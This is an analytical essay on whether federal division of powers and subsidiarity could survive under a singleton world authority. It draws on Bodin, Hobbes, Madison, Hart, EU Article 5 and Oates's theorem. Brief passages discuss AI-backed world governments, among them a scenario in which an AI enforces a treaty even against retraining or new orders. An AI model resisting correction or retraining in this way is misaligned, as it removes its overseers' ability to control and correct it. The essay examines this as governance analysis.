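# Federalism, subsidiarity and layered sovereignty under a single world authority

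## What a singleton is and what federal systems divide

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level, strong enough that no rival can threaten it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, which covers both an elected world republic and a superintelligent machine that governs the planet. Federalism, a much older subject, concerns governments at different levels, each responsible for its own matters, as in Switzerland or the United States. Two related ideas are subsidiarity, the principle that a higher level acts only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim sufficiently, and layered sovereignty, in which more than one level has final authority over something. Together, these subjects raise the practical question of whether markets, governments and cultures could stay free to differ under one supreme world authority, and what would keep them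 free.

The centre is the top level of any such order, whether a federal government, an organ of the United Nations or a singleton. The units are the governments and communities below it (states, provinces, cantons, member countries).

### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) attributes two powers to the agency at the top. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

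The definition leaves open what kind of thing the agency is. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated everyone else. Bostrom would also count a set of fundamental values that all sufficiently advanced cultures came to share, together with the people who held them. A moral code of favouring fellow followers would qualify too, if everyone adopted it and it was prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole world's actions. A singleton could therefore exist without a capital city or officials. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

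Bostrom's case for a singleton is that any of these arrangements could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a scramble for space that uses up the resources the competitors are after. The case against is that if the singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too, because outside checks, including emigration from a badly run state, no longer operate. He adds that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable, and he thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form. If he is right about the stability, the units may be permanently bound by the terms they get at the founding.

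Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine at the top might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting only to enforce background conditions such as security. It might work to increase internal diversity, and a good singleton might maintain an "ecology" of different societies as insurance against its own mistakes. He also warns against assuming that a singleton would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as expanding their own powers.

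In this last remark, Bostrom claims only that some possible singletons would have such habits and that others might not. He does not estimate how likely the restrained kind is or describe a mechanism that would keep it restrained. The diversity is also conditional, since his machine increases it "if doing so would promote its ability to achieve its goals". LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton* puts the same idea more guardedly, allowing diverse forms of organisation inside a singleton only within strict limits and with no choice between ruling systems. Diversity is compatible with the loss of that choice if the units may choose everything about their own government except the authority above it.

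### Why the two powers pull apart

Taxation and territory, Bostrom's examples of what a singleton controls, are among the main things that federations divide. In the United States, Congress and most of the states tax incomes, each under its own law. Congress cannot carve a new state out of an existing one unless that state's legislature agrees. India's Parliament has more power over state boundaries. It can redraw them by ordinary statute once it has asked the affected legislature for its views, and in 2014 it created the state of Telangana from part of Andhra Pradesh although that state's assembly had rejected the bill. Federations therefore differ in how much control over territory they give the central government, but all of them leave some to their member states.

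No federal centre has fully had the first power. All have existed alongside foreign states that could fight them, and several have faced member units that could do the same. The American federal government needed four years of war to defeat eleven seceding states. The Soviet Union, formally a federation, ended in December 1991 after the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve it.

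Existing federations divide the second power under centres that lack the first, and that lack may well be part of why the division holds. A centre that needs the units' taxes, soldiers and votes, and that could lose a fight with enough of them, has reasons to respect the division. A federal singleton would have no such reasons unless someone supplied them.

One could try to dissolve the puzzle by definition, and say that an authority which shares out taxation is not a singleton at all. Bostrom's wording doesn't require that. He speaks of an *ability* to exert control, and an authority can have an ability that it leaves unused. But this reading has a price, since whatever the centre leaves to the units it could also take back. It helps to separate legal supremacy, having the final word in law on a matter, from effective supremacy, having the means to prevail over any opponent whatever the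 law says. A charter can deny a singleton legal supremacy over schools or land. No charter can deny it effective supremacy and leave it a singleton. (Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, the classic theorists of sovereignty, doubted that even the legal kind could be split.)

The more familiar idea of a world government requires less than a singleton does. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, starts from Max Weber's definition of the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate violence within a territory, and extends it to all of human civilisation. Such a government could ban practices that competition would otherwise force on everyone, but it might also fall. Assadi imagines one that lasts a million years and then dissolves into competing successor states. Bostrom's first power is supposed to prevent such a collapse for as long as the singleton chooses to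 continue existing.

### Four kinds of layered state

For someone drafting a charter, the most useful way to sort layered states is by who can change the division of powers.

In a unitary state, the central legislature can merge the country's territorial units, redraw their boundaries or change what they do by ordinary law. In December 2014, the French parliament adopted a law that cut the number of regions in European France from 22 to 13, and no region could veto it.

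Under devolution, a unitary state gives lawmaking powers to regional bodies but keeps the legal right to take them back. The UK Parliament at Westminster created the Scottish Parliament through a 1998 Act that preserves Westminster's power to make laws for Scotland. By convention, Westminster does not normally legislate on devolved matters without Scottish consent, but the UK Supreme Court held in 2017 that judges cannot enforce this convention. In Northern Ireland, Westminster used its legal right to suspend a parliament that had existed for half a century in 1972, and abolished it a year later.

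In a federation, neither level of government can change the division of powers alone. The usual procedure for amending the United States Constitution requires approval by two-thirds of each house of Congress and then by three-quarters of the states, currently 38 of 50. Thirteen states can therefore block an amendment that would give Congress a new power, and the states cannot use this procedure to remove an existing power unless Congress agrees.

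A confederation rests on an agreement among its units that can be changed only with every unit's consent. The American states formed one from 1781 to 1789, under the Articles of Confederation. Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax their inhabitants, and an amendment needed the approval of every state legislature. Rhode Island's refusal in 1782 was enough to block a proposed five per cent duty on imports. Assadi remarks that it is unclear whether America was then one state or many by Weber's definition, and that a worldwide confederation would be equally hard to classify as a world government or as many governments coordinating well. Bostrom's definition gives a firmer answer. A confederation on the American model would not be a singleton, because a congress that cannot collect an import duty when one small member objects does not have effective control over taxation.

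These categories describe law, and a unit can be more or less secure in practice than it is in law. Westminster could legally abolish the Scottish Parliament tomorrow, but the political backlash makes that very unlikely. A federation's amendment rule protects the units only while the centre obeys it, and with a singleton the worry is that the centre might stop obeying.

### The vocabulary of powers

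Lawyers call the legal power to act on a given matter a competence. Enumerated powers are the competences that a charter lists as belonging to the centre. The American list includes coining money, declaring war and regulating commerce between the states. Since no list covers everything, a charter also has to assign the remaining competences, called residual powers, to one level by default. The American constitution leaves them with the states or the people, while Canada's constitution of 1867 gave the general remainder to the federal parliament. The default matters more the longer a charter lasts, because it determines who governs matters the drafters did not foresee.

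Implied powers are powers that the charter does not list but that are inferred to be necessary for carrying out the ones it does. The United States Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and to borrow but does not mention a bank. Congress chartered one in 1791 on the ground that it would help with both. Some inference is unavoidable, since a centre that may do only what the charter spells out can hardly function. But a short list of powers interpreted generously may limit the centre less than a long list interpreted strictly.

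Two bodies above the nation state already work with such lists. One is the European Union, which has 27 member countries. Its treaties give common institutions the power to make law on listed matters, and national courts apply that law directly. Every member country must ratify a change to the treaties, and any of them may leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, and its decisions on peace and security can bind every member of the United Nations, though China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto them. It has no army and depends on member countries to apply the sanctions it orders and carry out the military action it authorises.

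Neither the EU nor the UN is close to being a singleton. Assadi observes that global institutions generally lack coercive authority and must rely on weaker incentives and penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it judges to be building weapons in breach of treaty. In his view, such organisations would become a world government if they gained the means to enforce their decisions directly. The limits on the EU and the UN have therefore applied to centres that their members could defy. Their history can show how wording drifts and how vetoes work, but it is much poorer evidence of whether a centre nobody can defy would respect the same limits.

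### World authorities backed by AI

Several writers have imagined a world authority backed by superintelligent AI that leaves room for differences among the places it governs. The best-known version is one sentence in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasters at AI Futures Project. In its "slowdown" ending, a committee of technology executives and American officials controls the most capable AI systems. American and Chinese systems then negotiate a treaty and design a successor built to enforce it above all else, even if someone later gives it other orders or tries to retrain it. Around 2030 a bloodless coup in China leads to elections, similar events follow elsewhere, and countries join a "highly-federalized world government" that bears the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control.

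The scenario does not list this government's powers or describe a court or a rule of amendment. It gives more attention to who controls hard power. It argues that the committee cannot hold that power indefinitely while leaving democratic politics mostly alone. The committee will either surrender control to Congress and perhaps the public, or subvert democracy and probably lock in its own rule, and the scenario treats both outcomes as plausible. Whether "federalized" is accurate depends on which one occurs. If the people in command of the AI systems can rewrite the division of powers by themselves, the member countries have devolution at best, whatever the government is called. The scenario stresses that its ending is a forecast rather than a recommendation, and that it rests on optimistic technical assumptions.

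Their later scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a recommendation. It starts from an international deal among the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China (Axios, *First look*, July 2026). Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but speaks only for himself, explains the eventual constitution in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems share human aims, they give the systems what he calls the sovereignty layer of government and keep the policy layer. An American president or a Chinese leader still makes the day-to-day decisions, but if someone attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch, the system in charge of the missiles won't launch them. This division between final control of force and everything else is close to the one between Bostrom's two powers.

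Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) comes closest to his nearly invisible enforcer. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects property, enforces contracts and defends against attack. The nightwatchman would keep a decisive advantage in the probe's colony. It would watch heavy industry and any new superintelligence there, and enforce a short universal code: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. It might also collect taxes. Otherwise the inhabitants would govern themselves as they wished. The nightwatchmen must be local because news of a violation could take millions of years to reach a distant capital.

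So the first power stays whole and most of the second goes to the colonies. The proposal leaves largely open how people would settle the contents of the code, and surveillance under the proposal would admittedly have to be fairly extensive. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Bostrom could leave that condition aside because he was only defining a term, but a charter has to meet it.

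### What a charter-writer has to settle

The drafter of such a charter must first decide whether supreme authority can be shared at all. If it cannot, every later clause only states what the centre currently intends. If it can, the drafter must decide which tasks really need the top level, write them as a list of powers, and set a default for everything off the list. Courts and legislatures will extend the listed powers, so the drafter needs some idea of how they do it. Emergencies put a different kind of pressure on the list, and the charter must set an end to emergency powers. Someone must also settle disputes over the limits of the centre's competence, and a judge whom the centre appoints and pays is an awkward choice.

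The units need limits as well as protection. A charter that lets them differ in everything would let one of them enslave its people or build a weapon that kills everyone, so all of them must obey some minimum rules. The drafter also has to stop a strong centre from seizing the wealth the units produce, and to keep it possible for people to move between units and perhaps for a unit to leave. The hardest problem is finding something that would hold the centre to these promises when it is far stronger than all the units together.

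## Deciding whether supreme authority can be shared

A charter that assigns some matters to the centre and others to the units rests on the assumption that supreme authority can be divided. Several influential writers on government from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century thought it could not. If they were right, one level under any charter is sovereign, with final legal authority over everything, and the other has only the powers that the sovereign grants it and can take back.

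### Bodin, Hobbes and Calhoun

The French jurist Jean Bodin, in *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576), defined sovereignty as "absolute and perpetual power". He identified it by its marks, the powers that only a sovereign has. The first is making law, and others include deciding on war and peace, appointing officials, levying taxes, granting pardons and hearing final appeals.

Bodin, in *Of the Different Kinds of Commonwealth*, a chapter of the same work, considers a state that splits these marks three ways. The people appoint officials, control spending and grant pardons. The nobles make the laws, decide on war and levy taxes. A supreme magistrate receives everyone's homage and hears the last appeals. Bodin argues that no such state has existed or could exist. Whoever makes the laws could forbid anyone to declare war, collect a tax or swear homage without his consent, while the magistrate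 could forbid everyone to obey anybody but himself. Only a fight would settle which of them had the final authority. As evidence he cites Denmark, which he thought had had no secure peace since its king had to share power with the nobility.

Bodin also explained real states that looked divided by arguing that officials hold their powers in trust, so a power belongs to whoever can take it back. Other writers saw the Roman Republic as a mixture of monarchy, aristocracy and democracy, but Bodin called it a democracy because the Senate's authority came from the people, who could veto its decisions. This argument is too easy to apply, because someone who assumes in advance that supreme authority must have a single holder can describe almost any division of power as a loan from that holder.

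In *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes, writing just after the English Civil War, argued that supreme authority cannot be shared because "powers divided mutually destroy each other". If a church and a king can both declare what the law is, he argued, every subject has two masters, and the country risks civil war unless one gives way. He also objected to dividing power within a civil government. He thought that where an assembly controls taxes, one man commands the army and new laws need the consent of several parties, the state sometimes fails to pass good laws and more often runs out of money.

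John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and a defender of slavery, used the same doctrine to argue against central authority. In November 1832 his state declared two federal tariffs void within its borders, and President Andrew Jackson asked Congress for power to enforce them with troops. In his Senate speech of February 1833, *On Nullification and the Force Bill*, Calhoun said that one might as well speak of "half a square" as of half a sovereignty. He argued that the states had delegated the exercise of certain powers to a common agent but had not surrendered the powers themselves.

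In *A Discourse on the Constitution and Government of the United States*, Calhoun also concludes that sovereignty is indivisible, but he sees no difficulty in dividing the *powers* that go with it among different agents. He argues that sovereignty remains with the people of each state because the states never gave it to anyone. On this view, a charter can distribute powers in any way, and the dispute is about who can take them back.

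Hobbes and Calhoun agree that there can be only one sovereign, but Hobbes used this doctrine to support the crown and Calhoun used it to support South Carolina. A drafter therefore can't use it to determine which level of government is sovereign.

### The regress

Behind the doctrine is an argument about what happens when two authorities disagree. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that two bodies each have the final word on some matters.
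2. Sooner or later they will disagree about which of them a matter belongs to, since no list settles every case in advance.
3. If nobody has authority to settle the disagreement, force will.
4. If somebody does, the powers of both bodies extend only as far as that somebody decides, so the settler is the real sovereign.
5. Suppose that rules limit the settler too. Then someone must judge whether the settler has kept them, and that judge is the real sovereign, unless rules limit the judge as well.

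Hobbes argued that setting the laws above a sovereign also sets a judge above him with power to punish him. That judge becomes a new sovereign, who needs a third above him, "and so continually without end". The chain can stop only at someone whom no law binds. *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* is German lawyers' term for the power to decide how far one's own powers, or another body's, extend. If Hobbes's argument is sound, whoever has that power has all the others too.

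Calhoun's *Fort Hill Address* (1831) applied this to the United States. It argued that if the general government can determine "exclusively and finally" what powers it has, the states are not sovereign. On this view, leaving the decision to the Supreme Court doesn't help, because the Court is part of the general government. But Calhoun's own remedy, which let each state judge for itself, raises the same regress for the general government. If South Carolina has the last word on federal power within its borders, the general government has only the powers there that South Carolina admits, and its powers can differ from state to state.

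### Replies to the regress

The German jurist Johannes Althusius answered Bodin in his *Politica* (1603). In his account, families and guilds form cities, cities form provinces, and cities and provinces form the commonwealth, each by agreement and each still running its own affairs. Althusius accepted that sovereignty is indivisible, but he held that it is subject to law and belongs to the whole associated body rather than to a ruler. The ruler administers it on agreed terms. Representatives of the parts may remove a ruler who breaks those terms, and in extreme cases a part may leave.

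Althusius turns Bodin's idea of a trust against kings, though the parts of a state still need the means to act on their rights. Emden, the city he served as legal adviser for most of his career, defied its count with the help of a Dutch garrison. *The World's Constitution* (Webb 2025) proposes a world state in a similar spirit, which would spread power over many "spheres" of social life instead of copying the nation-state at global scale.

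The American framers went further and claimed to have divided supremacy. McConnell (2024) describes their three options in 1787 in *Why States Rather Than a Single Consolidated Nation?*: a consolidated nation, a confederation, and a mixture for which he finds no precedent in world history. James Madison defended the mixture in *The Federalist 39* (January 1788). He wrote that under the proposed constitution the states would hold "distinct and independent portions of the supremacy", and neither level would be subject to the other within its own sphere.

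Bodin's example assumes a lawmaker who can command or forbid *whatever he wishes*, and Madison denies that premise. A body with that power would certainly take over the powers of the others. But a legislature that can make law only on listed matters has no power to forbid the states to govern the rest.

Madison anticipated the regress and admitted that a tribunal under the general government would decide disputes about the boundary between federal and state jurisdiction. He thought some such tribunal was essential to prevent "an appeal to the sword". He argued that this left the division of authority intact because the tribunal would have to decide impartially and by the constitution's rules. A follower of Hobbes would reply that Madison had assumed what he needed to prove, which is that rules can bind a judge whom nobody can overrule.

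Madison answered Calhoun's doctrine in *Sovereignty* (1835), pointing out that Virginia had divided its sovereignty when it let Kentucky become a separate state. He added that two states could merge completely if both agreed, and saw no reason why two states, or twenty, could not merge in part. The Kentucky example is weak because the question is whether two authorities can both be supreme over the same person, and a Kentuckian had only one state government over him both before and after the separation. The partial merger is a better argument. It also answers Calhoun's objection that a constitution founded by separate states could not create a partly national government. If separate states can agree to become a single nation, then being separate when they agree does not determine what kind of government they can create.

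But Madison concedes in the same note that federal law could not be supreme if someone else had the final say on what it meant. He thus comes very close to accepting the right of final judgment that, according to Calhoun, would end state sovereignty.

Other Americans held that sovereignty was indivisible but belonged to no government. James Wilson, in *Pennsylvania Ratifying Convention* (December 1787), agreed that a "supreme, absolute and uncontrollable authority" must exist somewhere. The English jurist William Blackstone had placed it in Parliament, but Wilson placed it in the people. Three days earlier, in *Elliot's Debates*, he had said that the people had not parted with it and had "only dispensed such portions of power" as the public welfare needed. On this view, both levels of government are agents of the people, and neither can enlarge its own mandate. Calhoun's theory was similar,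 except that he treated the people of each state as a separate sovereign. A sovereign people also needs some way to act, such as elections, conventions or, as a last resort, arms. Under a central authority that ignored all of these, the people would be sovereign in name only.

Calhoun himself quoted a passage from the Swiss jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui that suggests a way out of the regress. He used it to prove that constitutions are compacts, in a reply to Senator Daniel Webster eleven days after the speech about half a square, reprinted in *Calhoun on the Constitution*. In the passage, a people commits different parts of the supreme power to different bodies, which act independently of each other but remain "subordinate to the laws from which those rights are derived". Each body has "a particular part of the Sovereignty". The laws therefore stand above every body, an arrangement that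 Hobbes thought impossible.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how supreme authority could be legally limited. He was arguing against John Austin, who in 1832 had defined law as the commands of a sovereign, someone whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. On that definition, a legal limit on the sovereign makes no sense. Hart asks the reader to imagine a king, Rex, whom everyone is used to obeying. Rex dies, and his son issues a first order. Nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying the son, but the order is law at once because people already accept a rule about who may legislate. That rule comes before any particular sovereign, and it can also limit the subjects on which the sovereign may legislate. A legislature can therefore be limited without having a superior to obey. If it goes beyond its permitted subjects, what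 it passes is invalid, like a will made without witnesses.

For Hart, then, the chain of authority ends in a practice, the standard that judges and other officials share for telling what counts as law, which he called the rule of recognition. He also denied that whoever settles disputes must be sovereign. In a game with an official scorer, the scorer's rulings are final, even when they are mistaken. But he still has a scoring rule to apply, and the players can tell their game from one in which the score is whatever the scorer likes. If his rulings stray too far from the rule, they will stop playing or find that they are playing the other game. This argument supports Madison's tribunal, which could have the final say without being sovereign. It also shows that the tribunal's impartiality depends on other people who know the rule and whose cooperation it needs.

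Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher, used Hart's idea to describe the European Union. National courts generally apply EU law because their own constitutions admit it, while the EU's court regards it as valid in its own right and superior to national law. In "Beyond the Sovereign State" (1993), MacCormick treated these as two legal systems with separate rules of recognition, governing the same people without a common superior. He argued that they could disagree without needing a superior or ending in a fight, since courts and governments can keep accommodating each other. He thought the member countries were no longer fully sovereign, but the EU had not become fully sovereign either. He compared sovereignty to virginity, which one person can lose without anyone else gaining it. By *Questioning Sovereignty* (1999), he was less willing to leave such conflicts legally unresolved, and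 he placed both systems under international law.

Hart's reply is the strongest objection to the claim that supreme authority cannot be shared. If he is right, dividing legal supremacy involves no contradiction, and federations do divide it, as they appear to. Bodin's prediction that arms will decide who is supreme is then only a warning. The American Civil War fits the prediction, but Switzerland since 1848 and Australia since 1901 have had no war between the central government and the member units. MacCormick's reply applies less well to a singleton, because it could impose its own interpretation, whereas the EU and its members have to accommodate each other.

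### Three ways to combine legal and effective supremacy

In ordinary politics, legal supremacy and actual control can already belong to different bodies. In 1965 the white-minority government of Southern Rhodesia declared independence from Britain. The British Parliament passed an Act asserting that it still had authority there, and in 1968 the Privy Council in London, the colony's final court of appeal, held that Parliament's law still prevailed. Within months Rhodesia's own High Court recognised the rebel constitution. Parliament remained supreme under British law but had no means of making the Rhodesian government obey it.

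A singleton could have the opposite combination, since only effective supremacy is part of Bostrom's definition. That leaves a charter-writer with three possible arrangements.

If the centre's decisions are final both in law and in fact, it is Hobbes's sovereign on a planetary scale, and it can end boundary disputes quickly. The units may still run a great deal, but only under devolution, and the centre can take a power back without breaking any rule. Nobody, including the centre's own staff, then has legal grounds to object.

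**The centre is unbeatable but legally limited.** This is coherent on Hart's account, since an order outside the listed powers can be void even if nobody can stop the centre from carrying it out. The limit also matters in practice when the administration is human, because thousands of judges, soldiers and tax officers have to decide whether to treat the order as law. If the limit is clear, they can all see at the same moment that they have grounds to refuse. Such a centre is therefore unbeatable only while its own officials cooperate.

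If a single AI system does all the officials' jobs, the only acceptance that counts is its own. In Hart's comparison of law to a game, the system is both the only player and the scorer. The charter then limits the system only if the system uses it to decide what it may do. The treaty-enforcing system in *AI 2027* is an attempt at this kind of limit.

One option is for the units to act jointly as the centre. Bostrom allows that a singleton's inhabitants or their representatives might decide its goals. There would then be no separate body above the units, though together they could defeat any one of them. Madison gives a reason to prefer this arrangement when he writes that a state becomes a vassal if it submits to an outside sovereignty in which it has no share, whereas in an equal and reciprocal surrender each community gains as much as it gives.

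If the units sharing supreme authority must decide unanimously, any one of them can block a decision, as Rhode Island blocked the import duty, and the order is no longer a singleton. If a majority can decide, an outvoted unit can no more resist the coalition against it than it could resist a machine. The units also need a shared means of force, and whoever commands it may become a separate centre of power after all. Bostrom's universal moral code might remove the need for such a commander, but a unit that came to reject the code could find all the others against it.

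### Telling a limit from a revocable grant

Hobbes argued that a sovereign subject to his own laws is subject only to himself, "which is not subjection, but freedom from the laws". Someone who makes a rule for himself can also release himself from it. If nobody can compel the central authority, it may seem able to release itself from every limit in the same way.

Scotland's relations with the Westminster Parliament are a useful test because the law favours Westminster so heavily. Scots voted for their own parliament in 1997, by 74 per cent, but Westminster kept the right to abolish it. In the Scotland Act 2016, passed after Scots rejected independence in 2014, Westminster declared the Scottish Parliament permanent and promised not to abolish it unless the people of Scotland voted for that in a referendum. The Act also put into statute the convention that Westminster will "not normally" legislate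 on devolved matters without the Scottish Parliament's consent.

The promise about consent was soon tested. In May 2018 the Scottish Parliament voted by 93 to 30 to refuse consent to the bill preparing British law for leaving the EU. Westminster passed the bill the following month, and ministers argued that the circumstances were not normal. The promise of permanence has held, but no government has seriously tried to break it, so its survival is weak evidence. On the orthodox view of British law, which goes back to the jurist A. V. Dicey, no Parliament can bind a later one, so a future Parliament could repeal the referendum requirement and then abolish the Scottish Parliament, each by a simple majority.

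This gives a drafter a fairly clear test. A provision is a limit, rather than a grant, only if the centre needs someone else's consent to end it. The referendum clause looks like a limit because it requires the consent of Scottish voters, but Westminster can delete the clause without asking them. To pass the test, a charter must also protect the clause that requires consent, so that the centre cannot change the amendment rule by itself.

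Even a clause that passes may have nobody to enforce it. In 1953 John MacCormick, Neil's father, asked a Scottish court to stop the new queen from using the title Elizabeth II, since Scotland had never had an Elizabeth I. He lost, but Lord Cooper, the presiding judge, remarked that the unlimited sovereignty of Parliament was an English principle with no counterpart in Scottish law. Cooper could not see why the Parliament created in 1707 should be free to alter terms that the treaty of union had declared fundamental, but he doubted that any court could act if it did. If he was right, those terms legally limit Parliament but no court will enforce them, and in daily practice such a limit is hard to distinguish from a grant.

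Whether a region's powers are a grant from the centre or a limit on it becomes clear when the centre gives an order it has no right to give. British judges would almost certainly apply an Act abolishing the Scottish Parliament, so in practice the Parliament's permanence is a grant that Westminster can revoke. If judges and officials would instead treat such an Act as void, that permanence would be a limit on Westminster, even with no foreign power ready to enforce it.

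Despite his theory, Hobbes recorded that some grants of power had proved hard to take back. Kings often conceded powers hoping to recover them whenever they liked. He thought this was bad reasoning, because foreign states would support whoever held the kings to their promises. The Pope backed Thomas Becket against Henry II, and the French backed the barons against King John. A singleton has no foreign states around it, so whatever makes it keep its word has to come from inside the order. The most direct place to look is among the people or machines that carry out its commands.

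## Deciding which tasks belong at the top

Even if a charter can bind a supreme centre, the drafter still has to decide which tasks to give it. The most widely used answer is subsidiarity, which began as a principle of Catholic social teaching and is now a legal test in the European Union. Both the Church and the EU had in mind levels of government with roughly similar abilities. The principle protects the units much less when the centre is better than they are at nearly everything.

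### From Catholic teaching to EU law

Pope Pius XI gave the principle its classic form in an encyclical, the Vatican's *Quadragesimo anno* (1931). He called it an injustice to give a larger association what "lesser and subordinate organizations can do". He was thinking of guilds and professional bodies at least as much as of local governments. Most of these had collapsed, he thought, and the state had taken over their work and was now overloaded. He accepted that changed conditions had put many tasks beyond small groups, but the larger body should help the smaller ones and never absorb them. (The Latin *subsidium* means help.)

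Pius's second argument, addressed to rulers, was that lesser matters would "dissipate" the state's efforts, and that a state that left them to others could act more powerfully on what it alone can do. This gives even an ambitious ruler a reason to delegate, as long as the ruler's attention is limited.

In 1963, Pope John XXIII's encyclical *Pacem in terris* applied subsidiarity to a world authority, which he thought necessary because some problems had become too large for individual states. *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter* (2011) applies it to the United Nations to determine which authority is "best suited" to make law on peace and security. Pius had asked a different question, whether a smaller body is able to do the task, and a body may be able to do something without being the best suited to do it.

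The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* traces the EU's version to 1984, when the Parliament adopted a draft treaty under which the common institutions would take on only tasks they could carry out more effectively than countries acting separately. The Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, made subsidiarity a general rule. The Lisbon Treaty, signed in 2007, kept the wording, added a reference to regional and local government, and gave national parliaments a role in enforcing it.

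### The test in Article 5

Article 5 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) amounts to a test in four steps:

1. The matter must lie outside the Union's exclusive competence, meaning the subjects on which only the Union may make law. Subsidiarity does not apply to those subjects at all.
2. The member countries must be unable to achieve the objectives of the proposed action "sufficiently", whether through national, regional or local government.
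3. The Union must be able to achieve those objectives better, because of the scale or effects of the action.
4. The action must be proportionate, so neither its content nor its form may go further than the objectives of the treaties require.

The Union may act only "if and in so far as" a proposal passes the second and third steps, so part of a proposal can pass while another part fails. A recent draft law on critical medicines is an example. When pharmacies in several countries run out of the same drug, there is a good case for securing the supply jointly. But according to Portfolio's *Orbán Viktor és a Fidesz hangos kritikusa volt Brüsszelnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the Swedish parliament and the French Senate objected to binding European rules where national systems already work. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, replied that each country could still decide what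 financial support to give.

The second step sets a standard, so a country that runs a service well enough keeps it, even if the Union would do better in the third step's comparison. Official explanations tend to blur the difference between the two steps. The EU's online summary, EUR-Lex's *Principle of subsidiarity*, states that the EU does not act unless its action is "more effective" than action at a lower level. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)493* (2024) includes a defence of an EU-funded marine data network on the ground that "no entity is better placed than the EU" to run it. The network pools data across whole sea basins, so EU action would probably have passed the second step too. But the reason given would justify EU action wherever the EU performed best.

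Both steps also take the objective as given. The legal scholar Gareth Davies has criticised subsidiarity for this, because the centre chooses the objective of its own proposal and the only question left is who can achieve it. If the objective is for every country to have the same rule, no country can achieve it alone.

### Efficiency and self-government

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) borrows the philosopher Andreas Follesdal's distinction between two ideas that subsidiarity combines. On the efficiency reading, authority belongs at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. On the self-government reading, communities have reason to decide the matters that mainly affect them, even when somebody else would decide better.

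Reading subsidiarity as a principle of efficiency usually gives the same result as reading it as a principle of self-government, because people on the spot tend to know more about local matters. The results differ when a town runs its schools slightly worse than a national ministry would, since handing the schools to the ministry would improve them but reduce the town's self-government.

The self-government reading does not determine which community counts, so a province can invoke it against the country, and a city can invoke it against the province. Somebody must also judge whom a matter "mainly affects", which is often what is in dispute.

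### Oates's decentralisation theorem

The American economist Wallace Oates stated the efficiency reading precisely in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). He assumed that each unit's public service benefits only its own people, and that any given level of service costs the same whether the centre or the unit supplies it. Under these assumptions, letting each unit supply the level that is efficient for its own people is at least as good as any uniform level from the centre, and strictly better if the efficient levels differ.

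In a simple example, one unit wants a service at level 2 and another wants it at level 8. Each unit's loss is the square of the distance between the level it wants and the level it gets. If each supplies its own service, both losses are zero. If the centre must supply one level to both, the best it can do is the average, 5, and each unit loses 3² = 9, or 18 in all. For any two units, the total loss from this shared level is half the square of the gap between the levels they want, so it rises quickly as the gap widens. Units wanting 4 and 6 would lose only 2 in all.

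Central provision can still be worthwhile when there are spillovers, meaning that one unit's choice affects another. The service might be sewage treatment on a shared river, where the upstream unit wants level 2 because the dirty water flows to its neighbour. A uniform central level that removed the harm to the neighbour completely would be worthwhile only if that harm exceeded 18. The units could instead deal with the harm themselves, with the downstream unit paying the upstream one to treat more. Central provision also has to do better than that bargain.

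The same example shows why the treaty's fourth step matters. Suppose the harm disappears once the upstream unit reaches level 4. The centre could impose a minimum of 4 and leave everything else alone. The upstream unit would lose 2² = 4 and the downstream unit would lose nothing, so the minimum is worthwhile if the harm exceeds 4. A harm of 10 would justify the minimum but not the uniform service.

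### A centre that can tailor its services

Oates's result depends on the centre supplying the same level to everyone. A centre that can supply different levels could choose 2 and 8, as the units do, or any pair that is better once it counts the spillovers. It could therefore never do worse than the units, and would often do better.

Oates later gave two reasons why real central governments fall short of tailoring services to each place. Local governments know more about what their residents want and what services cost, and political pressure makes it hard for a national government to treat some places more generously than others. In a 2003 article, the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate dropped the assumption that a central government must provide the same services everywhere. They found that when district representatives vote in a central legislature on services that everyone pays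 for, a majority can overspend on its own districts and neglect the rest. In their model, decentralisation can therefore be better even when the central government is free to vary services by district.

These are weaknesses of human governments. A superintelligent system at the top might ask all residents what they want, supply services at thousands of different levels and have no legislators with home districts to reward. People might still need to run a service themselves to find out whether they want a level of 2 or 8, but the system could arrange trials. If it is also well-intentioned, Oates's argument gives no reason for the units to keep any tasks.

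Only the self-government reading then protects them, and how well it does so depends on how the charter treats self-government. Suppose that each unit values making its own decision at 10. A centre that tailors its decisions to each unit would then be worth having only if its gains exceeded 20, and a centre that decides uniformly only if its gains exceeded 38. These thresholds give the units some protection, but if the charter treats self-government as one more quantity to weigh, a very capable centre could keep finding larger gains until they outweighed it. The protection is firmer if self-government is a right that only the unit can give up.

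### A centre that does everything better

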